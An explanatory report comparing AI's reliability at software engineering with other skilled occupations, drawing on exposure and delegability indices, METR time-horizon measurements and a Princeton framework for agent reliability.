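# How reliable AI is at software engineering compared with other skilled work, and how to judge claims about which jobs are harder

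## What can it mean to say that one job is harder than another?

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) write in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that it is the profession where the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) are furthest along, and that its members have adopted AI exceptionally fast. The tools they use run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own, including computer programs. Programming also has a reputation as difficult, well-paid work, so people often compare other jobs with it when they argue about what AI will do to lawyers, accountants or nurses. They draw two seemingly contradictory conclusions from the comparison.

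One claim is that programming is among the hardest office jobs, so once AI can do it, nothing else is safe. The entrepreneur Shumer (2026) made a widely read version of this argument in *Something big is happening in AI*. He described telling an AI system what to build, leaving his computer for four hours and returning to finished software, and wrote that people in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other fields were about to have the same experience. In *Will AI replace coders*, Vredenburgh and Wong (2026) reject this reasoning, which they summarize as, "if AI can write code, surely it can do anything requiring intelligence."

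The other conclusion is that AI succeeded at programming first because it was the easy case. In *Why Software Development Fell to AI First*, Griffith, an engineer for 35 years, writes that he had expected his field to be last because a single typing error can stop a program from working. He now thinks software came first because the work is organised so that results come back in seconds and tests run automatically. *Utility Barriers for AI Assistance in Knowledge Work* likewise treats coding as a special case, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most other professions to be better protected from the effects of AI than software is.

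These claims conflict only if "hard" means the same thing in both. Griffith attributes his own mistake to confusing two of its meanings, difficult for humans and difficult for AI. In everyday talk about jobs, people also use the word with at least three other meanings.

### Five meanings of "harder"

A job may be harder to learn, or harder to do well once learned. A pharmacist needs years of university study and a licence before filling a first prescription, while a salesperson can often start after a few weeks of instruction. But sales is harder to do well once learned, because a trained pharmacist fills nearly every prescription correctly, while an experienced salesperson still loses a good share of sales.

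Difficulty for a trained person is also a poor guide to difficulty for a machine. People once earned a living by calculating, and long calculations are very hard to get right by hand. William Shanks spent several years working out pi to 707 digits, finishing in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compares this with a computer that passed a billion digits in 1989. An experienced hotel cleaner, by contrast, seldom gets a room badly wrong. Arithmetic is trivial for machines, but robots have long been poor at finding and handling unfamiliar objects in a cluttered room. Even Shumer, who expects robots to take on physical work eventually, wrote in February 2026 that they were "not quite there yet".

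One job can also be harder than another because its results are harder to check. Plumbing is harder for a machine than legal drafting, because plumbers work in old houses with unfamiliar pipes behind the walls, but a plumber's work is easier to check. As Griffith points out, an experienced person looks over the repair, turns on the water and sees whether it leaks. Software can confirm that the cases a lawyer cites exist, but no tool can establish that the argument is sound or will persuade a judge, who may not rule for months.

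In the last sense, a job is harder if it is harder to hand over to AI. Law, trust or the need for someone to be physically present can prevent this even where a machine would do the job well. Advertising copy is hard to check, since its effect on sales may take months to appear, but a company is free to let AI write it. An American notary public confirms a signer's identity and witnesses the signature, which is easy to check but legally reserved for an officeholder. Shumer lists relationships built over years and roles with legal responsibility among the things AI will take longer to displace, though he thinks they will only delay it. Programming has few such barriers, so it is far easier to hand over than a notary's duties, even though it takes far longer to learn.

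The first claim depends on an unstated premise, that whatever is hardest for people is also hardest for machines. The human calculator is a counterexample. Shumer argues differently, calling AI a general substitute for cognitive work that improves at everything at once. He may be right, but this is a prediction about other occupations, and only results from those occupations can test it, not programming's reputation as a hard subject.

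The second claim has a gap too. If software offered unusually good conditions for AI, progress there is a poor guide to how soon AI will improve at other work. It does not follow that other work will stay out of reach, and Griffith does not think it will. He considers scientific research "tantalizingly close" to having the same advantages, and he reports that AI is already changing data analysis.

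### Two paradoxes about skill

Two older observations help to explain why difficulty differs between people and machines. The first is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. In his 1991 account, research groups in the early 1970s attached cameras and robot arms to computers whose programs already reasoned about as well as first-year college students. The robots needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, desk-sized computers played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, but the best robotic system for finding and moving the actual pieces was complex and unreliable. Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting".

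Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are efficiently organised for both, and people overlook the skill because everybody has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. Moravec argued that people are not very good at it, but that until recently they had nothing better to compare themselves with. He offered this explanation in hindsight, and he did not consider the gap permanent, because he expected computer hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years.

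Moravec's paradox undermines the idea that a job is safe from AI because people find it demanding. It is much less useful for comparing desk jobs. Programming, contract law and accounting all rely mainly on reasoning rather than perception or movement, so anyone who thinks programming is a special case among them needs another reason. To that extent, the paradox gives the first claim some support.

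Polanyi's paradox is that people know things they cannot express. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began his 1962 paper *Tacit Knowing* with the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*. The paper's first example is a cyclist, who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it. Similarly, people can recognise an acquaintance's face at a glance, though almost any description of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi extended the point to professional work, arguing that medical students can read the symptoms of each disease in a textbook but that this knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. To the objection that teachers do pass such skills on, he replied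 that a teacher's instructions leave a gap, which the pupil closes by discovering something the teacher was unable to say.

The economist David Autor applied Polanyi's idea to computers in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), arguing that it predicts much of the history of computerisation over the preceding five decades. A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote down, so nobody can program a skill that nobody can put into rules. Modern AI loosens this limit because it learns from examples. Phones now recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example, although nobody has written out how to do it. Karpathy's *Verifiability* describes the change as a move from automating what people can specify to automating what they can verify, meaning work whose results can be checked easily and reliably.

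Software is an unusual case under Polanyi's paradox. A working program is by definition knowledge that someone has spelled out for a machine. But the knowledge around it, such as what customers really need or why a colleague left an ugly piece of code alone for ten years, often exists only in people's heads.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

The word "job" is also ambiguous. A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as fixing a fault in a payroll program. A job is the set of tasks that one person does in one post, such as that of the developer who maintains a particular hospital's payroll program. An occupation is a category of jobs with similar main tasks, such as software developer or nurse.

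Occupations involve more than their names suggest. O*NET OnLine, the United States government's public database of occupations, says that software developers analyse users' needs to determine whether a design is feasible within the time and money available. A longer version of the list, *Software Developers*, adds consulting customers about proposals and coordinating the installation of systems. The boundaries between occupations are also partly a matter of convention. American labour statistics have counted programmers separately from software engineers for more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that, roughly, programmers only carry out a design, while software engineers are responsible for more of the process and are paid more. The claim "AI can do programming" therefore means different things depending on which of the two occupations the speaker has in mind.

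People arguing about AI and work often move between these levels without saying so. Someone sees AI complete a task and concludes that it can do the whole occupation, or that the occupation will shrink. Vredenburgh and Wong object both to inferring a model's effect on work from what it can do and to generalizing from coding jobs to all jobs. They compare AI to virtual reality, which technology leaders once presented as the next great workplace computer. After years of investment, businesses still use virtual reality mainly for a few purposes, such as training and design.

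### How a software change is made

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that refunds go missing when they pay partly with a gift card. Somebody first has to decide whether the money should go back to the gift card, to the bank card or to both in proportion, and whether the accounts department and the law allow it. An engineer then finds the relevant code and changes it. The engineer tests the change by running a collection of small programs that feed in known inputs and compare the results with the right answers, and adds a new test for gift cards. The engineer submits the change as a pull request, which is a proposal to alter the shared program, and a colleague reads and approves it in a step called code review. The team merges the change and releases it to customers. The code then needs maintenance for years. When the shop changes its payment company, for example, somebody has to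 understand the refund code again and adapt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor group these stages into three layers called decide, execute and deliver. Engineers move back and forth among them during a project. Writing code belongs to the execute layer and takes up less of the working day than outsiders tend to assume. A 2019 paper they cite reports that it takes between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. Even at the top of that range, developers spend more than a third of their time on other work. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama complains that popular accounts reduce the field to "the undergrad programming part", in which a student receives a description of a small function and writes it. Real practice includes moving millions of lines from an old programming language to a newer one, and documenting code that is a decade old.

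AI is used in this sequence in two forms. A coding assistant suggests code while a person writes, so it mainly affects the writing stage. A coding agent plans a change, edits the files, runs the program and tests it over many steps with little supervision. Fortune (2026) makes the same distinction between Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and coding through a chatbot. Using an agent changes the programmer's work considerably. In January 2026, the programmer Perry Metzger and his business partner used Codex, OpenAI's agent, to build an online word processor in two days. He thought it would otherwise have taken them at least two months. "Now, I supervise them as they do the work," he told Metz (2026), in *A.I. Isn’t Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet*.

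People differ widely in how closely they supervise coding agents. At one extreme, called "vibe coding", the user tells the agent what to make and never reads the code. Professional engineers more often keep control of the agent and take responsibility for what it produces, which is called agentic engineering.

People disagree about how far agents will spread into the outer layers. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that better AI alone will not be enough to automate deciding and delivering. Shumer describes leaving the design of an app to an agent, which then opened the app, clicked through it and corrected what was wrong, so it was already doing some of the deciding and some of the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a decision anyone can delegate to AI no longer gives a company an edge over its competitors, so human judgement moves on to larger decisions. As for delivery, they say that today's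 AI is too unreliable for teams to release critical software without fully testing and understanding it, and that society can choose to keep people accountable even if that changes. Much of their case is therefore about what is hard to hand over, the fifth sense of "harder", while Shumer's is about what is hard for a machine.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how dependably it does it. An old car that starts on nine mornings out of ten is capable of getting its owner to work, but if each morning's chance is independent of the others, the car has only about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of starting every day of a five-day working week. Researchers who measure the reliability of AI look at several things separately, including how predictable the failures are and how serious they are. A car that fails only in frost is easier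 to live with than one that fails at random, because the owner can check the forecast and take the bus. A car that won't start is a much smaller problem than one whose brakes fail on a hill.

Shumer reports that when he tests the finished app, "it's usually perfect". That is good evidence of capability, but it doesn't show how often the app fails or what the failures are like. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objects that Shumer is wrong about reliability and gives no data. Metzger, though enthusiastic, told Metz that the user has to watch the agent closely for mistakes and find ways to test its code.

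An episode from the same month shows how much the two can differ. The technologist Matt Schlicht used an AI bot to help build Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and within days thousands of agents were chatting on it. Security experts soon discovered a hole that exposed private information about the people running the agents. The site did what Schlicht wanted, and nobody trying it out normally would have had reason to suspect the fault.

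## Do existing rankings of occupations by difficulty agree?

Governments and employers have ranked occupations for decades, mostly to set pay and advise people choosing a career. Since 2013, researchers have also ranked occupations by how much of their work computers could do. The older rankings agree only loosely. The newest AI rankings agree closely, but largely because they all separate desk work from manual work. They are much weaker at comparing one desk job with another, which is the comparison needed to judge claims about programming.

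### Difficulty for people

O*NET groups occupations into job zones by the education, experience and training they require. O*NET OnLine's *Job Zones* lists four, from zone 1–2 (very little to some preparation) to zone 5 (extensive preparation). Electricians are in zone 3, software developers and accountants in zone 4, and lawyers in zone 5. A registered nurse can qualify with an associate's degree, typical of zone 3, or a bachelor's degree, typical of zone 4. The National Center for O*NET Development assigns the zones using answers from workers and occupational experts, and classifies or reclassifies about 100 occupations a year.

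Each zone matches a range on an older scale called specific vocational preparation, which measures the time a typical worker needs to reach average performance. Zone 3 corresponds to one to two years, zone 4 to two to four, and zone 5 to more than four. The match is rough, since O*NET OnLine's example for zone 3 is an electrician with three or four years of apprenticeship, nearly as long as an accountant spends at college. Official sources can also differ about the same work. O*NET OnLine describes zone 4 occupations as usually needing several years of experience or training, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists no related experience and no on-the-job training for people entering those jobs.

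The scale only goes up to average performance, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to become good. Developers share zone 4 with graphic designers and real estate brokers, and the zone doesn't show which of the three jobs is hardest to do well.

Large employers often set a job's pay grade by scoring it on several factors, such as the knowledge it requires and how closely a manager supervises it, and adding up the points. The Factor Evaluation System, which the US government uses for many office jobs, has nine factors and a maximum of 4,480 points. Up to 1,850 points are for knowledge, and at most 100, or about 2%, are for physical demands and the work environment combined. Britain's National Health Service allows up to 100 points out of 1,000, or 10%, for physical, mental and emotional effort and working conditions. Lifting patients and comforting bereaved families can therefore earn a nursing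 job a larger share of the points in the British scheme, whose designers chose to give such work more weight.

Points also apply to individual positions rather than whole occupations, so no general table ranks lawyers above electricians. The US government grades its electricians under a separate system for trades.

Pay is the easiest ranking to find, but difficulty is only one reason for high pay. Software developers earned a median of $133,080 in 2024, 63% more than accountants, who are in the same job zone. A more recent median of $135,980 puts developers 51st among the 825 occupations that *Software Developers* compares. Strong demand and a shortage of qualified people can push wages up even if the work is no harder than auditing. Licensing raises pay by limiting competition, and employers often pay extra for night shifts and for dangerous or dirty work. Nurses earn about 15% more than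 accountants, and licensing and night shifts probably explain part of the difference. Some difficult work is also poorly paid, such as that of public defenders, who usually earn far less than commercial lawyers with the same degree.

### Difficulty for machines

*The Future of Employment*, first circulated in 2013 by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, is the best-known early ranking of jobs by their risk from computers. It estimates the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine O*NET ratings of things they thought would be hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score the other occupations. The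 probabilities are therefore extrapolated from expert guesses made years before today's language models.

| Occupation | Usual preparation | Median pay, 2024 | Frey and Osborne's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Law degree | $151,160 | 3.5% |
| Software developers | Bachelor's degree | $133,080 | 4% (applications), 13% (systems software) |
| Registered nurses | Associate's or bachelor's degree | $93,600 | 0.9% |
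| Accountants and auditors | Bachelor's degree | $81,680 | 94% |
| Electricians | Apprenticeship | $62,350 | 15% |

The five occupations rank in a different order depending on whether they are compared by preparation, pay or automation risk. Accountants need as much education as developers, yet Frey and Osborne considered accountants far easier to automate than electricians. Frey and Osborne also gave computer programmers a 48% risk of automation, compared with 4% for application developers.

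In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks instead of whole occupations. They called a task exposed if a large language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. Exposure estimates what AI could speed up and does not forecast job losses. A task scores 1 if the language model alone is enough, 0.5 if the saving would need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. Human annotators and GPT-4 both rated the tasks, and later researchers have mostly used GPT-4's ratings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 gave 13.5% of tasks a 1 and 41.4% a 0.5.

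The International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) explains that earlier measures identified lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs as vulnerable, while more recent ones give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

### From a task statement to an occupation score

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much of each task a person could hand over to an AI agent. Its October 2026 index starts from the 18,796 task statements in O*NET. One statement for software developers, for example, is about modifying existing software to correct errors or improve its performance.

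The researchers send a language model the task statement, the occupation's title and a fixed description of what publicly available agents could do in October 2026. The model replies with a level from 0 to 3:

- Level 0: AI has no meaningful role.
- Level 1: AI helps, but a person stays involved at every step and produces the result.
- Level 2: an agent completes substantial parts alone, but a person must perform an essential step or check the work.
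- Level 3: an agent completes the whole task, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

The model also estimates how long the task takes a person and marks barriers, such as a need for physical presence or a legal requirement that a human sign. Two models made by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate every task. Where their ratings differ, the lower level counts.

Next, the researchers weight each task. O*NET has workers rate how important a task is, from 1 to 5, and how often they do it, from 1 to 7. The researchers multiply the two ratings and divide by the total for the occupation. The occupation's score is the combined weight of its tasks at level 2 or 3.

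Suppose an occupation has three tasks, each weighted by its importance times its frequency. Drafting reports gets 4.5 × 6 = 27, advising clients gets 4 × 4 = 16, and filing forms gets 3.5 × 2 = 7. The total is 50, so the weights are 54%, 32% and 14%. Both models rate drafting at level 2 and filing at level 3, but one rates advising at level 1 and the other at level 2. The lower rating counts, so advising adds nothing to the score, and the occupation scores 54% + 14% = 68%. If the higher rating counted instead, the score would be 100%.

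In the real index, 47.6% of tasks are at level 2 and only 2.4% at level 3. Level 3 is most common among tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, by the models' own estimates. Longer tasks usually combine several steps, and a single step that needs a human keeps the whole task at level 2.

The two models' ratings have a weighted kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and small disagreements count less than large ones. That is fairly high, but the models still gave different levels to 32.5% of tasks. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño applied the scores to employment around the world, 35.3% of working time was at least partly delegable according to Sonnet's ratings alone, and 51.4% according to Haiku's.

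The average score is 69.9% for professionals, a group that includes developers, lawyers, accountants and most registered nurses. Craft workers, who include electricians, average 17.4%. These averages clearly separate electricians from the other four occupations, but the gap between professionals and clerical workers, who average 78.3%, is much smaller.

### What people have built agents to do

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, collected about 888,000 "skill" files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, instead of asking an AI model for its opinion of each task. A skill file gives an agent written instructions for a recurring piece of work. The researchers used software to measure how similar in meaning each file's description was to each of about 18,000 O*NET task statements, and averaged the results by occupation. Computer programmers ranked first of 748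 occupations, software developers fourth, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons last.

To compare this with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, Lee and colleagues split the occupations into a high and a low group on each measure. They then divided the number of occupations that were high on both by the number that were high on at least one, and got 0.33. This figure measures overlap, not correlation. Two unrelated measures that each put half of all occupations in the high group would also give 0.33, because a quarter of occupations would be high on both and three quarters on at least one. The older probabilities are therefore close to useless for predicting where people build agents, but the new ranking does not reverse them.

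The GitHub index is closer to recent AI rankings. Its rank correlation is 0.47 with a version of Eloundou's score, but only 0.26 with a measure of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship.

Programmers probably come first partly because people who publish agent instructions on GitHub are unusually technical. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 53,000 skills from a separate marketplace and got similar results, so GitHub's membership is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But early adopters probably wrote most of those skills too. A file also shows only that somebody tried to delegate a task, and the instructions in it may not work.

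### How far the scores depend on choices

Using AI to rate AI is a weakness. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño asked Sonnet to rate 1,500 tasks again after telling it that it was a coding agent with tools. The share of tasks it rated at level 2 or 3 rose from 37.6% to 56.8%, although the tasks and definitions were the same. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, also found that more than 20% of the labels changed when they changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

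A small check of the delegability index suggests that AI models don't exaggerate what AI can do, at least compared with human raters. A group led by one of the index's authors rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. The group chose the same level as the models' consensus for 71% of the tasks and rated AI as more capable overall. Of the 50 tasks the group thought an agent could do completely, the consensus put 42 at level 2. The group was not independent of the study. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so the check can't be used to measure how much people disagree with one another.

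Task lists are another problem. O*NET OnLine lists 17 tasks for software developers. Two of them describe supervising programmers and other technical staff in almost the same words, so an index can count that work twice. None mentions code review. One-sentence descriptions also leave out workers' tacit knowledge, and this omission may matter most in advanced professions. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, Lee and colleagues found lower scores where pay was higher. They could not tell whether such work is too hard to put into instructions or whether professionals choose not to write them.

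Weights can change the result even more than ratings do. Eloundou gives half a point to tasks that would need additional software, which is a judgement about how much unrealised potential should count today. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues kept the ratings fixed, varied only this weight, and counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit for such tasks, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. More evidence about AI cannot show which figure is right, because that depends on what the index is for.

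The same researchers also built a new index using seven AI models, updated definitions and evidence from news and research. Its ranking is broadly similar to Eloundou's, but some occupations' scores changed a lot. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Someone checking how exposed a particular job is could therefore get opposite answers from the two indices, even though they look almost interchangeable on average.

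Some researchers also consider the consequences of failure. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four AI models rate 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and the harm an error could do. An activity can score no more than 0.3 if an error could bring serious litigation, and it scores zero if an error could injure or kill someone. The index therefore partly measures how hard an activity is to hand over, as well as how hard it is for a machine. The harm ratings are also uncertain. For the activities on which the models disagreed most, their average risk rating was 2.51 out of 5, compared with 2.86 from experts in law, management and related fields.

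### Whether exposure scores predict use

Mouchel and colleagues argue that planners need records of what workers are doing with AI as well as exposure scores, which show what they could be doing with it. A profession that adopts new tools slowly may have low use even if AI could already do much of its work. Supporters of exposure scores do not claim that the scores forecast what employers will do. Mouchel and colleagues also think better methods can fix some of the scores' faults. When they gave the models relevant news, research and descriptions of the workplace, changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index used a different method. According to Aix-Marseille University, its makers surveyed 1,640 workers and held several rounds of expert discussion before building an AI tool to predict the scores.

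Agreement between indices is another argument in their favour. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reports in *AI and Jobs* (2025) that it found similar labour market results with five different exposure measures. The delegability index has a correlation of 0.93 with Eloundou's score, even though one is about handing work over and the other about saving time. This makes it less likely that either ranking merely reflects its wording. But Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little to existing ones, and they accept that it does not provide a new ranking of occupations.

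The scores correlate somewhat with actual use. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports a correlation of 0.64 between Eloundou's score and Claude use across 756 occupations, and 0.69 for the best version of the newer index. These figures overstate the relationship, because the measure of Claude use counts a task only if Eloundou's rating for it was at least 0.5. It therefore leaves out any use of Claude for lower-rated tasks, which would be evidence against the scores.

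Mouchel and colleagues therefore also looked only at tasks that had passed this filter. Given one task that counts as used and one that does not, a random guess at which is which is right 50% of the time. A guess based on Eloundou's rating is right about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. With the newer ratings, this rises to 64% to 67%, or 60% to 64% when they are rounded to the same three-step scale. Eloundou's rating is nearly useless for predicting which of the feasible tasks people bring to Claude, and the newer ratings are only moderately good at it.

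Use also varies greatly among tasks that look feasible. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) found that Claude covered 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although AI could theoretically speed up 94%. Among computer programmers, coverage was 75%. These figures partly reflect who uses Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) found a correlation below 0.4 between measures based on chatbot conversations and measures based on surveys, so rankings can differ considerably depending on how use is measured.

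Exposure scores are good evidence that today's AI can help developers and accountants with more of their work than electricians. They don't reliably show whether accounting is harder or easier for AI than programming, because the differences between desk jobs are so small that changing the model, prompt or weighting can alter them. To settle that comparison, researchers would need to give AI both kinds of work and measure how well it does.

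## How reliably does AI complete software tasks?

The best AI agents of late 2026 succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a human expert roughly a week, provided the tasks are clearly specified and a program can mark the results. They do worse in everyday use. At OpenAI, researchers' agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two results differ partly because success was defined differently in each.

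### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

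An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results to predict the chance of success for a task of any length. METR then reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and it has even odds on four-hour tasks. Its odds are then two to one (67%) on two-hour tasks and four to one (80%) on one-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon is four hours and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

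In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. By May the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent solves nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new measurements that include much longer tasks, so the 16-hour warning about the older collection does not necessarily apply to them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon is doubling about every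 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original study's main authors wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The growth rate is easier to estimate because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000.

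The same proportional increase in the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as the time a task takes humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, but increases steadily beyond that. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

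### What a time horizon does not mean

A four-hour time horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long an agent works alone, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent can succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others that take an expert about as long, so a four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance at every four-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

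The human times come from people new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who has maintained an online shop's refund code for years would probably fix a bug in it much faster. So an agent with a two-hour time horizon may be unable to do what that person does in two hours.

People can't safely delegate every task shorter than an AI's time horizon. A researcher writing for METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging and hard to detect. METR can't yet measure time horizons at such high success rates. Measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If marking errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be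 zero.

How long a task takes a person does not always predict how difficult it is for AI. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. Yet OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and the METR researcher does not know why. METR also expects time horizons to differ enormously between software and other kinds of work.

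### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent that always solves half its tasks has the same average score as one that solves every task half the time. A group at Princeton University that includes Narayanan and Kapoor has developed measures that distinguish between them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

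- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be right or wrong.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how serious the consequences are.

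Outcome consistency is one part of consistency. To calculate it, the researchers run each task several times and find p, the share of runs that succeed. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks, ten times each. The first always solves the same five tasks and always fails the other five. The second solves each task in five of its ten attempts. Both are 50% accurate, but they differ in outcome consistency. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. For the first agent, p is either 1 or 0, so every task scores 1 and its outcome consistency is 1. For the second, p is always 0.5, so every task scores 0 and its outcome consistency is 0. An employer could learn which tasks to give the first agent and do the rest another way.

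Outcome consistency scores fall quickly as results become mixed. A task that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. A high score can also reflect consistent failure. The least accurate agent in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* completes 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of another agent that completes 71.1%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests covered general tasks rather than coding. GAIA has 165 tasks for an assistant that can browse the web and handle files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 airline tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. The team ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, different data formats and deliberate tool failures.

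Accuracy improved considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched their average success more closely. Better calibration doesn't always help a user find the mistakes. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which tasks it got wrong. The models' ability to separate their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

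The overall gain looks small partly because of how the researchers built the score. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and all 15 agents score at least 0.84 for robustness, so that part has little room to rise. The score also counts whether an agent takes the same steps each time, which is useful to an auditor but may not matter to a customer who only wants a working result. Overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, so the most reliable agent is less than half as far from a perfect 1 as the least reliable.

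The Princeton group added four newer models to the final version of the study. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The group also corrected an error in its formula for outcome consistency, which had given zero to any task with mixed results. A task with four successes in five runs had scored 0 instead of 0.36. The tracker has no results yet for the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2.

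METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough comparison with software. GPT-5 either always completed or always failed about two thirds of the tasks, which gives those tasks an outcome consistency of 1. With six runs, a task with mixed results can score at most 0.44. GPT-5's outcome consistency across all the tasks was therefore between about 0.67 and 0.81, within the 0.55 to 0.87 range of Princeton's 15 agents. The tasks were close to the limit of what GPT-5 could do, and it was probably more consistent on easier ones.

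### How errors compound

Long tasks have many steps, so even a low error rate can cause frequent failures. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent corrects every error the check finds, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The chance of success over 100 steps then rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

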